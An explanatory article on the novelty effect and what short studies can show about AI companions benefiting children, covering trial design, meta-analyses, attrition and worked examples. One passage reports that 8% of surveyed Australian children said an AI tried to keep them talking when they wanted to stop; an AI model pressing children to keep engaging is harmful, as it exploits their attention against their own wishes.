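# The novelty effect and the evidence that AI companions benefit children: what short studies can and cannot show

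## What is the novelty effect, and what would count as a lasting benefit?

The novelty effect is a temporary gain in attention, effort or enjoyment that occurs because something is new and shrinks as it becomes familiar. Education researchers have worried about it for decades, since schools keep adopting new technology and trials of that technology often end within weeks. The glossary of *Transitions in Student Motivation During a MUVE-Based Ecosystem Science Curriculum*, a study of a science course set in a virtual world, describes an improvement in learning "attributable to increased interest in the new technology", which tends to diminish as students get used to it. In 1983, the educational psychologist Richard Clark argued that novelty explained part of the advantage that trials had found for teaching by computer.

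AI companions raise the same worry. These are conversational programs, on a phone or inside a toy or robot, that present themselves as a friend or respond to a person's feelings. Supporters hope they will ease children's loneliness and give shy children somewhere to practise talking. Most studies of them with children last a single session or a few weeks, when a novelty effect would be largest.

### Other reasons a new product can look good

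Suppose a school gives one class a chatbot that asks pupils about their day, and after two weeks the pupils report feeling less lonely. Novelty could explain the change, but so could the Hawthorne effect, in which people change because they know someone is studying them. A paper diary might have the same effect if a researcher came to collect it every Friday. The change could also be an expectancy effect. Pupils who have heard that the chatbot helps may feel better because they believe it, or may tell the researcher what they think he or she hopes to hear.

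Ordinary boredom can look like a fading novelty effect. Children tire of almost any task they repeat, so if pupils enjoy a chatbot less in week six than in week one, that alone does not show that their early enjoyment came from novelty. They might have tired of a worksheet just as fast. Better evidence would be that pupils using the chatbot start well ahead of pupils using worksheets and the lead then shrinks. Even then, the lead may have shrunk because the worksheet group caught up, not because the chatbot's benefit faded.

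In practice these effects overlap. Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (2026), in *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes*, gave 48 people four pairs of products to compare: mice, keyboards, search engines and AI chatbots. The two products in each pair worked identically and differed only in cosmetic features, such as colour, and in whether they were labelled "old" or "new". Up to 77% of participants preferred the "new" product, and the "new" label raised ratings of the search engine by up to 7.1%. With the chatbots, people rated whichever version they preferred up to 11.6% higher than the other. Performance changed less, though people missed their targets 9.7% less often with the "new" mouse.

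Ma and colleagues treat novelty as a kind of placebo effect, a broader use of the term than in education research. A label works through belief, which could last beyond the first few weeks, when a chatbot is no longer unfamiliar. Still, they found that opinions shifted more easily than performance did, which is a warning for any study that relies on asking children whether they liked a chatbot or felt better after using it. They also describe an experiment by Pataranutaporn and colleagues, who found that people used and perceived an AI system differently depending on whether they had heard it described as caring, manipulative or neutral. Companies usually describe companions as caring, so a child may expect this before the first conversation.

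Results can also improve over time through a familiarization effect, a gain that appears, or returns, as users learn to use a tool well. Rodrigues, Pereira and colleagues reported both a novelty effect and a familiarization effect in one longitudinal study of game elements used outside games, *Gamification suffers from the novelty effect but benefits from the familiarization effect*. A short trial can therefore overestimate or underestimate a product's lasting benefit, and it is not obvious in advance which.

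### Trials, comparisons and effect sizes

Comparing children who already use AI with children who don't is a poor way to find out how AI affects them. In a survey of Americans aged 9 to 17, reported in Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), 54% of daily AI users said they felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used AI less than once a month or never. AI may make children lonelier, lonely children may turn to AI, or something else may cause both the loneliness and the AI use. Common Sense Media acknowledges that a single survey cannot determine which explanation is right.

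A randomized trial assigns people by chance to either the treatment being tested or a comparison condition, which is whatever the other group does instead. With enough people, chance makes the groups similar at the start, so a later difference between them probably comes from the treatment. Researchers usually report that difference as an effect size, which is the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average.

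In an invented trial of 200 ten-year-olds, half get an AI companion for four weeks and half get nothing. At the end, all of them fill in a loneliness questionnaire on which higher scores mean more loneliness and the standard deviation is 10 points. The companion group averages 39 and the comparison group 42. The 3-point difference gives an effect size of 3 ÷ 10, or 0.3 SD. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average child with a companion is less lonely than about 62% of the children without one.

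If the comparison children had received a new drawing app instead of nothing, and had averaged 40, the effect size would have dropped to 0.1 SD, although the companion and the children using it would have been the same. This is because the drawing app would have provided some of the benefit of getting something new and taking part in a study. A parent choosing between a companion and nothing might reasonably want the original effect size, at least for the next four weeks, but a claim that the companionship itself helps requires the smaller one. Neither figure measures whether the benefit lasts to month six.

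### Four things that "it helped" can mean

Enjoyment is the easiest benefit to measure, because a researcher can ask the child or watch the child's face. It has some value in itself, but children can enjoy a tool that changes nothing else in their lives, and their feelings about AI are often mixed. For *Talking to machines* (2026), Herbert, Lister and colleagues surveyed 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17 on behalf of the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator. Among those who had used an AI assistant or companion, 85% said it had at some time made them feel something positive, and 45% said it had made them feel liked, valued or accepted. However, 47% also reported a negative feeling, most often confusion.

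Minutes or sessions of use are not reliable evidence of benefit, even if children tend to drop what does nothing for them. A person can feel driven to return to something without enjoying it much, and product design can also increase use. Of the Australian children who had used these tools, 8% told Herbert and colleagues that one had tried to keep them talking when they wanted to stop. In the American survey, 42% of daily AI users said that going without AI for a month would be very or somewhat hard, which could mean that they find it very useful or that they are dependent on it.

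Researchers can also measure outcomes in the rest of the child's life, such as loneliness, anxiety, vocabulary or time spent with friends. The results may differ depending on whether the child still has the companion or has given it up. Which result matters more depends on what the companion is meant to do. If it promises company at bedtime, the benefit can be real even if it ends when the child stops using it, just as glasses are useful although they improve sight only while worn. If it promises to teach a shy child how to start a conversation, researchers need to test whether the child can do so after the companion has gone.

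"Lasting benefit" can mean that a product keeps helping for as long as a child uses it, or that the help remains after the child stops using it. A companion could provide either benefit without the other. A novelty effect casts doubt on claims of the first kind. Claims of the second kind face another problem, fadeout, in which a measured benefit shrinks after an intervention ends.

### How long is a long study?

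A phrase like "a six-month study" can refer to how long an intervention lasted or to the period over which researchers measured people. For example, a child might talk to a robot once and answer a questionnaire six months later. That study has a long follow-up, meaning a measurement taken some time after the intervention ended. It can show whether the effect of one conversation persists, but not whether the robot would still appeal to the child after twenty conversations.

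A long study that tests children only once, at the end, can also miss a novelty effect. If children keep a companion for six months, a steady gain and a gain that peaked in the second week and then mostly faded could give the same final score. To see novelty wearing off, researchers have to measure repeatedly while use continues. They also have to measure the comparison group repeatedly, or they will mistake ordinary boredom for a novelty effect.

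A trial's length is also only a rough guide to exposure. Habituation, the weakening of a response to something encountered repeatedly, depends on how often a child encounters it. In the same four-week trial, one child may have forty conversations and another two. Some children will stop using the product (disuse) and some will drop out of the measurements (attrition), so a trial can cover much less exposure than its length suggests.

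### Companions, assistants and the blurred line between them

Herbert and colleagues distinguish AI companions from AI assistants by how companies market them. Companies sell companions, such as Character.AI and Replika, mainly as sources of friendship, emotional support or romance, or as a remedy for loneliness. They sell assistants, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, mainly as tools for tasks and learning. Gill's *Synthetic companionship in an age of disconnection* instead defines a companion by its design, as a system that adapts to the user's preferences and emotional state, keeps the interaction going (for example, by starting conversations and recalling earlier ones), and invites attachment by presenting itself as something like a person who cares.

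Both distinctions are getting harder to apply. Assistants now offer memory, personalisation and human-like conversation too, and Herbert and colleagues expect the two categories to become less meaningful over time. Children already ignore them to a large extent. Half of the Australian children who had used an assistant had used it for something personal or social. Assistant users were more likely to have sought personal advice from the AI (46%, against 28% of companion users), while companion users were more likely to have used it socially, to chat about interests, role-play or flirt (43%, against 28% of assistant users). Similar shares had talked about feelings or problems (20% with assistants, 23% with companions), though the companion figures come from only 77 children.

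Here, an emotionally engaging AI companion means any conversational AI that presents itself as a friend or responds to feelings, whether it runs on a screen or in a toy or robot. This includes a general assistant when it behaves that way, because what happens in the conversation matters more to the question of lasting benefit than how the product is marketed.

### How many children use them

Estimates of how many young people use AI companions depend heavily on how companions are defined. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) reports that 72% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used one. Herbert and colleagues put the share at 8% of Australians aged 10 to 17. Country, age and year account for some of that gap, but the definition probably accounts for most of it. According to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025), the American survey defined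 companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want", which could include ChatGPT and Claude. The Australian researchers counted only products sold as companions.

Questions about what children do with AI are more informative. McClain, Anderson and colleagues asked American teenagers about using AI for casual conversation and emotional support in *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026). Ofcom, the British communications regulator, included a question about using AI as a friend in *Children's Online Experiences* (2026).

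| Survey | Country and ages | Date | General use | Companion-like use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert and colleagues | Australia, 10–17 | February–March 2026 | 78% have used an AI assistant | 8% have used an AI companion; 4% in the past four weeks |
| Common Sense Media | US, 9–17 | March 2026 | 67% have used an AI chatbot | 37% of AI users have discussed feelings or personal problems with AI |
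| McClain and colleagues | US, 13–17 | September–October 2025 | 64% use chatbots | 16% have had casual conversations; 12% have sought emotional support or advice |
| Ofcom | UK, 8–17 | Published May 2026 | 56% have used AI | 11% of AI users have used it as someone to talk to or "as a friend" |
| Common Sense Media | US, 13–17 | April–May 2025 | Not comparable | 72% have used a companion, broadly defined |

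Two of those percentages are shares of AI users. As shares of all children, they are roughly 32% in the American survey of 9- to 17-year-olds and 6% in the British one. General AI use is high elsewhere too. EU Kids Online (2026) surveyed 28,465 children aged 10 to 16 in 19 European countries between April 2025 and April 2026 and found that about two-thirds regularly used AI tools.

Both teenagers and younger children use AI for personal reasons. Among American AI users, 29% of those aged 9 to 12 had discussed feelings or problems with AI, compared with 48% of those aged 16 and 17. In Australia, younger children were more likely than teenagers to use these tools just to hang out or chat about their interests (21% compared with 15%). None of these figures covers children under eight or separates out talking toys and robots.

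In the Australian survey, Herbert and colleagues asked children who had talked to ChatGPT about personal matters how soon they had started. Only 9% said they did so the first time they used it, while 34% started after using it a few times and 35% after using it lots of times. These answers rely on memory. Most children also first use ChatGPT for other reasons, so they may open up sooner to a toy that introduces itself as a friend. But if many children take weeks to start talking about personal matters, a researcher who watches one session will mostly see first impressions, and may miss the benefits and harms of later conversations.

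Gill calls the evidence on companions "threadbare" and proposes tracking users for 6 to 18 months. Such studies are slow and expensive, and children are already using the products, so parents, schools and regulators will have to rely largely on shorter studies for some time. Which claims of benefit could a study of one session or a few weeks support?

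## Do the gains from classroom technology shrink in longer trials?

Longer trials of computers in schools have generally found smaller gains than short ones, but it is much less clear that novelty is the reason. The best-known figures appear in Clark's 1983 review of research on teaching with media. Clark took them from a meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of many earlier ones) by Kulik, Bangert and Williams, who compared computer-based teaching with conventional teaching in secondary schools. In studies lasting up to four weeks, pupils taught with computers scored 0.56 standard deviations (SD) higher on average. The gap was 0.3 SD in studies of five to eight weeks and 0.2 SD in longer ones.

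If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.56 SD moves an average pupil to about the 71st percentile, while an effect of 0.2 SD moves them to about the 58th. A school that bought computers because of the four-week results might have expected nearly three times the benefit that the longest studies found.

Clark also reported a counterexample. In Kulik, Kulik and Cohen (1980), *Effectiveness of Computer-Based College Teaching*, the average gain in examination scores across 54 studies was 0.25 SD, or about three percentage points, and it was almost unrelated to the length of the study (the correlation was -0.08, where 0 means no relationship and -1 means that longer studies always go with smaller gains). The comparison was between courses that used the computer for part of a semester, usually a week or two, and courses that used it throughout, although Clark mistakenly described the shorter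 studies as lasting an hour or two. That range is wide enough for a large novelty effect to show up, but with so few studies a modest one could have gone undetected. College students may also have found computers less exciting than schoolchildren did.

### Clark's larger worry, and Kozma's reply

Clark thought these studies probably had a more important problem than novelty, which was that teaching usually changes when a new medium is introduced. A team that builds a computer course also rewrites the explanations, chooses new exercises and decides what to leave out. If its pupils do better than pupils in the ordinary class, the reason may be the better lessons, and a good teacher might have achieved the same results by teaching those lessons with a blackboard.

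The college studies gave Clark some support. The average gain was 0.51 SD where different teachers taught the computer class and the conventional class, but only 0.13 SD where one teacher taught both. Whether the same teacher taught both classes was the only one of the 19 study features Kulik and colleagues examined that had a statistically significant relationship to the size of the gain. They offered another explanation, which, like Clark's, does not depend on novelty. Preparing a computer course forces teachers to set out objectives and write new materials, which may improve their conventional classes too. In that case the same-teacher studies would underestimate the computer course's effect.

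Clark concluded that media only deliver instruction, much as a truck delivers groceries without changing anyone's nutrition. Kozma (1994), in *Will Media Influence Learning?*, replied that we should ask whether media *will* influence learning once designers make proper use of what each medium can do. One of Kozma's examples was ThinkerTools, a program in which children used a joystick to apply forces to a moving dot and worked out the laws of motion from what happened. After using it daily for two months, a class of 42 sixth graders (aged about 11 or 12) outscored high-school students who were on average six years older and had just spent two and a half months studying the same physics from a textbook.

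That is an impressive result, and two months is long enough for some of the excitement to fade. But the children also had a new curriculum, with predictions, experiments and class debates, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the software. Kozma's other main example, a series of mathematics problems on videodisc, supports the case for media even less. Both groups watched the video story, but their teachers then taught problem-solving differently, which is just the kind of difference in method that Clark had in mind. The group that solved problems within the story averaged 58% on a new video problem, against 29% for the other group.

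Kozma makes a smaller but more persuasive point that the computers in the early studies, which could do much less than those of 1994, were in effect a different medium. The same caution applies to chatbots, which have changed far more in the past few years than classroom computers did in that decade. An old study may still be useful for predicting how quickly people tire of something new, but it is a poor guide to how much a current chatbot can offer after the novelty fades.

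Clark's argument also applies to AI companions. Suppose a companion asks a child each evening to name one good thing that happened at school, and the child becomes happier. A parent asking the same question, or a notebook with the question printed on each page, might have worked as well. A longer trial would not show whether the AI contributed, because the question's benefit could last for years either way.

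### Why short and long studies are hard to compare

*Effectiveness of Computer-Based Instruction* (Kulik and Kulik, 1991) updated the earlier analyses with 254 controlled studies of learners from kindergarten to adulthood. The average gain was 0.30 SD, and short studies again produced larger gains than long ones. Gains were also larger in published studies than in unpublished ones, and in studies where different teachers taught the computer and control groups. If short studies also tended to have these other features, one of those features may explain their larger gains.

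In a hypothetical example, one team tests a fractions app for two weeks in a single school, using a quiz it wrote itself. Another team tests the same app for a year in 40 schools, using the state mathematics examination. The first team finds a gain of 0.6 SD and the second a gain of 0.15 SD. The results could differ this much even if pupils found the app equally interesting all year, because the trials also used different tests and different numbers of schools. The smaller gain in the longer trial is therefore not enough to show that the novelty wore off.

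The choice of test might account for much of the difference. A quiz written for a two-week unit can closely match the app's lessons, while a state examination covers much that the app never taught. *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Kulik and Fletcher, 2016) reviewed 50 evaluations of software that adapts its teaching to each learner. The median gain was 0.66 SD, but gains were much larger in evaluations that used locally written tests than in those that used standardized ones. Long trials have more reason to use standardized tests, because a school system that has paid for a year's teaching usually wants to know how it affected the results the system already reports.

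Sample size can also make gains appear to shrink in longer trials, even if no pupil loses interest. With 25 pupils in each group, a difference has to reach about 0.57 SD to pass the usual test of statistical significance, compared with about 0.12 SD with 500 in each group. If journals prefer significant results, most of the small studies they publish will have found a large effect, whether because the product was good or by luck. Short studies are often small, so their published gains can be larger on average than those from longer studies.

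Teachers can also make gains smaller in longer trials. An enthusiast may volunteer to run a two-week pilot, but a year-long trial across many schools has to include teachers who would rather not be in it. A school should take this effect into account, because ordinary use also involves reluctant teachers, but this is not a novelty effect among the pupils.

These differences can also hide a novelty effect. Developers may run long trials only on products that did well in short ones, and teachers may get better at using a product as the year goes on. *The Comparative Effectiveness of Web-Based and Classroom Instruction*, a meta-analysis of adult training, found the opposite of the secondary-school pattern: web-based courses taught factual knowledge better than classrooms in long courses and where trainees had control over their learning. Sailer and Homner's meta-analysis of gamification (the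 use of game elements outside games) found no significant relationship between an intervention's length and its effect on learners' behaviour. Comparing short with long studies can therefore suggest a novelty effect but can do little to confirm one.

### Studies that follow the same students

A better approach is to follow one group of students with the technology and another without it through the same months. Rodrigues and colleagues did this with 756 students taking introductory programming at the Federal University of Amazonas in Brazil. The students practised on a website that marked their code automatically. In 2016 the site had no game. From 2017 it included a medieval fantasy game in which correct solutions strengthened a student's character and the class worked together to defeat a monster. The researchers compared activity on the two versions over seven successive two-week periods.

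Over the 14 weeks, students with the game submitted 17.5% more solutions, spent 48.6% more time writing code and logged in about three times as often. Their advantage in solutions submitted changed most clearly over time. It was moderate to large in the first four weeks, not significant from week 5 to week 10, and small to moderate in the last four weeks. Their advantage in coding time was large at first, became small after week 4 and recovered only slightly. Their advantage in logins stayed large throughout, with a dip around weeks 7 and 8. Overall, the effects began to fall after week 4, began to rise again between weeks 6 and 10, and did not return to their early peak.

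A four-week trial would have measured this game's effect when it was strongest, while a trial covering only weeks 7 and 8 might have concluded that the game no longer led students to submit more work. Rodrigues and colleagues argue that studies of gamification shorter than 12 weeks are likely to give unreliable results.

The researchers attribute the recovery to familiarization, because students needed time to learn how the game worked. That is plausible, but the class was also trying to reach the end of a map and beat a monster before the course finished, so the late rise might have been a final push. Students were also not randomly assigned to the groups. The 138 students without the game took the course in 2016, while the 659 with it took the course in 2017 or 2018 (41 students appear in both groups), and the instructors changed from year to year. If examinations or holidays fell in different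 weeks in 2016, the gap between the groups would have changed for reasons unrelated to the game. The researchers also judged the U shape by eye from graphs. They measured activity, not how well students could program at the end, and submitting more solutions can mean more practice or more mistakes.

Still, earlier studies have also found an early decline. Rodrigues and colleagues review several that compared gamified and ordinary versions more than once. Sanchez and colleagues found that game elements improved psychology students' results on the first of three tests but not on the other two. Mavletova found that adding a story and rewards to online surveys for children and adolescents had benefits the first time, but two months later these had gone, and on some measures the gamified survey did worse. In a study by Tsay and colleagues, the advantage shrank during the first term of a university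 course but lasted through the second, after the teachers had changed the game. Hanus and Fox found no early advantage in motivation and a disadvantage later, so novelty can at best partly explain gamification's disappointing results.

### When the new thing is a conversation partner

The study closest to AI companions is *Stimulating and sustaining interest in a language course* (Fryer, Ainley and colleagues, 2017). It followed 122 students at a Japanese university who practised spoken English with both a fellow student and Cleverbot, a chatbot that based its replies on its past conversations with people. Over a 12-week course, each student did three speaking tasks, each once with a fellow student and once with the chatbot. The researchers randomly split each class in two, so that half began with the chatbot and half with a person, and the students swapped a week later. After each conversation,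 students rated their interest from 1 to 6.

| Speaking task | Interest with chatbot | Interest with human partner | Human lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.75 | 3.85 | 0.10 |
| Second | 3.35 | 3.72 | 0.37 |
| Third | 3.37 | 3.75 | 0.38 |

Interest in the chatbot fell significantly between the first and second tasks, by about a third of a standard deviation, and then levelled off. The drop came after only one introductory session and one experimental conversation. Interest in the human partner barely changed, so boredom with speaking tasks is unlikely to explain the drop.

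Fryer and colleagues call the drop a novelty effect, which would mean that students got used to a chatbot that was as good as ever. But they also suggest that students may have decided that talking to Cleverbot was not authentic practice, which would mean they had found out that it was not very good. Interest ratings can't distinguish between these explanations, and the same problem affects studies of children who meet a robot repeatedly. The chatbot also never drew more interest than the alternative it was compared with, which is some evidence against the novelty explanation. However, the researchers had let everyone try it three weeks earlier to reduce its novelty, so some of the excitement may have gone before they began measuring.

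After allowing for students' earlier interest in the English course, their interest in the second conversation with a human partner predicted their later interest in the course, but their interest in the second chatbot conversation did not. A child might likewise enjoy chatting to an AI companion without wanting to talk to other people any more than before.

*Chatbot learning partners*, by Fryer, Nakao and Thompson, tested 91 of the same students again about five months after the first study. Their interest in the chatbot had partly recovered, but the evidence for this is weak, because the reported test statistic (t = 1.82, with 90 degrees of freedom) is significant only if the researchers were looking for a rise and would have disregarded a fall. Students who thought the chatbot helped them learn more stayed interested even when it misunderstood them, while those who merely found it convenient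 did not.

If the recovery is real, a break may have made the chatbot feel new again. Fryer and colleagues suggest that teachers space out its use. Spacing is a problem for researchers, though, because a study in which a child uses a companion only once every three weeks may preserve novelty that would wear off within days if the child kept the companion in their bedroom.

Cleverbot was also much worse at conversation than the chatbots children use now. In the follow-up, students complained that it gave nonsense answers and often failed to understand their speech. A current chatbot should lose fewer users for those reasons, but it is still unclear how many would get bored with one that worked well.

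### What the meta-analyses of AI chatbots add

Meta-analyses of more recent chatbots disagree about how the length of an intervention affects learning gains. Wu and Yu's 2023 meta-analysis of 24 randomized studies found that chatbots had a large effect on learning and that the effect was stronger in short interventions. Wu and Yu suggested that the novelty had worn off in the long ones. *The Impact of ChatGPT on Students' Academic Achievement*, by Liu, Zuo and Lu, combined 37 studies published between 2022 and 2025 and found an average gain of 0.58 SD, with the largest gains in interventions lasting 5 to 10 weeks.

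If novelty were the main influence, the shortest interventions should have done best in both meta-analyses. A peak at 5 to 10 weeks could mean that students needed time to learn to use ChatGPT well. However, Liu and colleagues also found the largest gains in studies with 21 to 40 participants, as we would expect if small studies with disappointing results tended to go unpublished. If many of those small studies lasted 5 to 10 weeks, teachers could learn nothing about ChatGPT from the apparent best length. The two meta-analyses also differ on age. Wu and Yu found larger effects in universities than in schools, while Liu and colleagues found no significant difference between educational levels.

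Another prominent meta-analysis has been withdrawn. In May 2025, Wang and Fan reported a gain of 0.867 SD from using ChatGPT, based on 51 studies. *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025)* described many errors in how they had extracted data from those studies. Springer Nature retracted the article in April 2026 because of discrepancies in the analysis (University of Edinburgh, *Ben Williamson reflects on Springer Nature retracted paper on ChatGPT in education*, 2026), which it said undermined confidence in the analysis and its conclusions (GovTech).

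In the same month, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) corrected *Effect of chatbot-assisted language learning*, their 2023 meta-analysis. The correction changed several figures in the table that compares different kinds of study, in some cases by swapping the values of neighbouring rows. This is much less serious than a retraction, but it affects the kind of comparison that a reader interested in trial length would want from a meta-analysis.

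Alyssa Lawson and colleagues re-examined the studies behind two meta-analyses of ChatGPT, including the one by Wang and Fan, to see whether the ChatGPT and comparison groups had received similar teaching apart from the chatbot. Most of the studies had not matched the groups properly, as the education researcher Ben Williamson explains in *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*, a post republished by the National Education Policy Center. Clark made the same complaint in 1983.

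*Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, by František Bartoš and coauthors, examines 1,840 effect sizes from 67 meta-analyses. They found severe publication bias, and results that varied too much between studies for an average to mean much. They think AI plausibly helps people learn, but they consider the evidence too poor to support recommendations for schools. *Research Syntheses on AI in Education Offer Limited Educational Insights*, a commentary on the same literature, identifies the choice of outcome measures as a major weakness.

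Wu and Yu's disagreement with Liu and colleagues is not worth trying to resolve by counting studies, because publication bias alone could make short studies look better, or make one range of study lengths stand out by chance. The repeated measurements by Rodrigues, Fryer and their colleagues come from far fewer students, but they are better evidence on whether an effect fades.

### A toy model of fading novelty

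Simple arithmetic shows how much a short trial could exaggerate if novelty did fade. Suppose pupils learn new material each week, and a new tool improves their learning partly because it is useful and partly because it is new and they try harder. Let the effect on each week's learning, in SD, be

0.2 + 0.5e^(-t/3)

where *t* is the number of weeks since the tool arrived. The 0.2 is the benefit that remains for as long as pupils use the tool, and what survives after they stop is a separate matter. The second term is the novelty bonus. It starts at 0.5 and halves about every two weeks, so the total effect starts at 0.7 and falls towards 0.2. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from any study.

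At the end of the trial, pupils take a test that weights every week's material equally. If the same pupils tend to do well each week, so that the spread of scores stays about the same, the measured gain is the average of the weekly effects. For a trial of *T* weeks, that average is 0.2 + (1.5/*T*)(1 - e^(-*T*/3)).

| Length of trial | Average effect (SD) | Effect at the end (SD) | Share of average due to novelty |
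|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 0.48 | 0.33 | 58% |
| 8 weeks | 0.37 | 0.23 | 47% |
| 16 weeks | 0.29 | 0.20 | 32% |

In this example, a four-week trial would find more than twice the lasting benefit. Even the 16-week trial would overestimate it, because its average includes the exciting first weeks. A researcher who measured only what pupils learned in the final week would get a figure very close to the lasting benefit, because the novelty has almost gone by then. The average can fall without pupils losing what they gained, because they still learn more each week than they would have without the tool, though by a shrinking margin.

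The secondary-school figures that Clark cited fall faster than those in the table. If novelty explained the whole decline, the lasting benefit of those computers would have to be less than 0.2 SD, because an average that includes the early weeks is higher than the level at which the benefit settles. But differences in tests, teachers and publication probably account for part of the decline.

Which column matters depends on the outcome. Vocabulary accumulates, so a vocabulary test at the end of a trial reflects all the weeks before it. Loneliness mostly doesn't accumulate, so a questionnaire about how lonely a child has felt this week would come closer to the effect at the end of the trial. After four weeks, it would give 0.33 instead of 0.48, which overstates the lasting benefit less. This is a small advantage for studies of companions, provided the researchers don't rely on how the child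 felt after the first conversation.

The model would not hold if the effect followed a U-shaped course like the one Rodrigues and colleagues describe. Suppose the weekly effect were 0.6 for four weeks, 0.15 for the next four, and 0.4 from then on. The average over eight weeks would be 0.375, almost the same as in the table. But the lasting benefit would be 0.4, twice that in the table, and an eight-week trial would slightly underestimate it. A researcher with a single test at week 8 could not tell the two cases apart. One who measured every week might see the effect at 0.15 and give up on the tool just before the effect recovered.

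The model also assumes that every pupil uses the tool every week and takes the final test, but in a long trial many pupils will miss the test.

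## How do dropout and disuse distort long trials?

Attrition leaves researchers with no final result for a child, perhaps because the child changed schools, was off sick on the day of the test or lost interest in the study. But a child who stops using a companion in week 3 can still fill in a loneliness questionnaire in week 12, and researchers can count the result.

Long trials tend to have more dropout and disuse, because each extra month gives children more time to lose interest and families more time to move away. In trials of companions, disuse can also cause dropout. A trial of mathematics software can use school tests, which pupils take whether or not they use the software, but hardly anyone routinely measures children's loneliness. If researchers send the loneliness questionnaire through the companion's app, they get no further answers from children who delete the app.

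### Why missing children matter

Random assignment makes for a fair comparison only if researchers compare everyone they assigned. The *Attrition Standard* of the What Works Clearinghouse, which reviews education research for the US Department of Education, gives the example of a study in which more of the pupils who usually score high remain in the group with a new product than in the comparison group. The product will then probably look effective even if it did nothing.

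Overall attrition is the share of all participants with no final result, and differential attrition is the gap between the two groups' shares. Suppose researchers assign 50 children to each group, then lose ten from the product group and five from the comparison group. Overall attrition is 15% and differential attrition is 10 percentage points. Even equal losses can cause bias if bored children leave one group and busy children leave the other.

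The Clearinghouse estimated how much bias each combination of overall and differential attrition might cause, then set a conservative and a liberal standard for how much is acceptable. The trial with 15% overall attrition and a 10-point difference between groups fails the conservative standard but passes the liberal one. Reviewers use the conservative standard when the intervention is likely to affect who leaves the study, as with a voluntary programme to stop teenagers dropping out of school. That standard probably also suits trials of AI companions, since children can tire of them.

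Under the What Works Clearinghouse's *Standards Handbook* (2017), a trial with high attrition cannot get the top rating, but it can get the second-best if the children left in the two groups were similar at the start. That check is useful but limited, because two groups can begin equally lonely and still differ in something the researchers never measured, such as how easily the children make friends. Weidmann and Miratrix report in *Missing Presumed Different* that Britain's Education Endowment Foundation largely disregards a trial's results if attrition exceeds 50%.

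*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) shows how to judge whether missing pupils could overturn a result. It randomly assigned pupils preparing for GCSE science, an exam usually taken at 16, to either an AI tutor called Medly or their usual revision. Of the 929 pupils who took the first test, 644 took the second. Attrition was 27.7% with Medly and 33.2% without it. Among pupils who took both tests, the Medly group scored 2.56 marks higher, or 0.33 SD.

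The researchers call this an intention-to-treat effect, and they did count pupils in the group they had been assigned to, however little they used Medly. But no analysis can recover the scores of pupils who never took the test. Suppose the missing comparison pupils would have scored the same as the others in their group. For Medly's advantage to disappear, the missing Medly pupils would have had to average about 4.7 marks, compared with 13.95 for those who took the test, which seems unlikely. If they would have averaged 3 marks less than the Medly pupils who took it, though, the advantage would fall to about 1.7 marks, so it is less certain how much Medly helped than that it helped at all.

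### A worked example

Suppose researchers give 100 children a companion and compare them with 100 who get nothing. All of them answer a questionnaire on which a higher score means feeling more connected to other people. Sixty of the children given a companion still use it at week 12, and their scores have risen by 5 points on average. The other 40 have stopped, and their scores have not changed. The comparison group has gained 1 point.

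If the researchers look only at users, the benefit is 5 - 1 = 4 points. An intention-to-treat analysis includes all 100 children given the companion, whose average gain is (60 × 5 + 40 × 0) ÷ 100 = 3 points. The benefit is therefore 3 - 1 = 2 points, half as large.

The 4-point estimate may be wrong even for the children who kept using the companion. Those 60 children chose to continue, while the comparison group includes both children who would have kept using a companion and children who would have quit. Suppose that, without a companion, the would-be users gained 2 points and the would-be quitters lost half a point, which still gives the comparison group an average gain of 1. The companion would then have raised its users' scores by only 3 points, and the fourth would reflect existing differences between children who continue and children who quit. Intention-to-treat analysis still gives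 the right average for the whole group, because it doesn't require guessing who would have quit.

Now suppose the 40 children who stopped never answered the final questionnaire, so the researchers don't know their average gain. If it was *m* points, the benefit is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4*m* - 1, or 2 + 0.4*m*. The researchers have to consider a range of values for *m*.

| Average change in the 40 missing children | Benefit across all 100 |
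|---|---|
| 10 points worse | -2.0 |
| 2 points worse | 1.2 |
| No change | 2.0 |
| 5 points better | 4.0 |
| 10 points better | 6.0 |

If no child's score can move by more than 10 points in 12 weeks, the data are compatible with anything from a harm of 2 points to a benefit of 6. Researchers can narrow this range by assuming, for example, that the quitters did no better than the users and lost no more than 2 points on average. The benefit is then between 1.2 and 4 points, but the narrowing comes from the researchers' judgement, not the children's answers. Leaving out the missing children gives a benefit of 4 points, which amounts to assuming that the quitters gained as much as the users.

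If 20 of the comparison children are missing as well, the widest range grows to between -3.8 and 8.2 points. A study of 2,000 children with the same results and the same shares missing would have the same bounds as a study of 200.

### School software and the "5 percent problem"

Studies of school software often report gains only for pupils who used it as recommended. Laurence Holt's *The 5 Percent Problem* (Education Next, 2024) lists several such results for mathematics programs: 0.26 SD for Khan Academy, 0.22 for i-Ready, 0.20 for DreamBox and 0.14 for IXL. Khan Academy recommended at least 30 minutes a week, and 4.7% of pupils in its own study of 99 school districts used it that much. Holt says the shares for the other programs were similarly low.

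If those 4.7% of pupils gained 0.26 SD and the rest gained nothing, the average gain across all pupils would be about 0.01 SD. That estimate is probably too low, since a pupil who practises for 20 minutes a week presumably learns something. But it helps explain how a district could buy a program backed by an impressive study and see no change in its results.

The 0.26 SD may also overstate the benefit for pupils who met the target. Holt quotes a teacher, Hilary Yamtich, who points out that more motivated students are more likely to choose to use Khan Academy. Teachers' motivation may matter as much. The DreamBox study found that differences in use depended more on what teachers and schools did than on what pupils preferred, and a teacher who makes sure everyone practises may be a better teacher in other ways.

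American rules do little to discourage this kind of evidence. Holt notes that low-performing schools spending certain federal funds must choose products with evidence from at least 300 students, but no rule specifies what share of users those students must represent. A developer with 10,000 users could meet the requirement with data from only the most diligent 3%.

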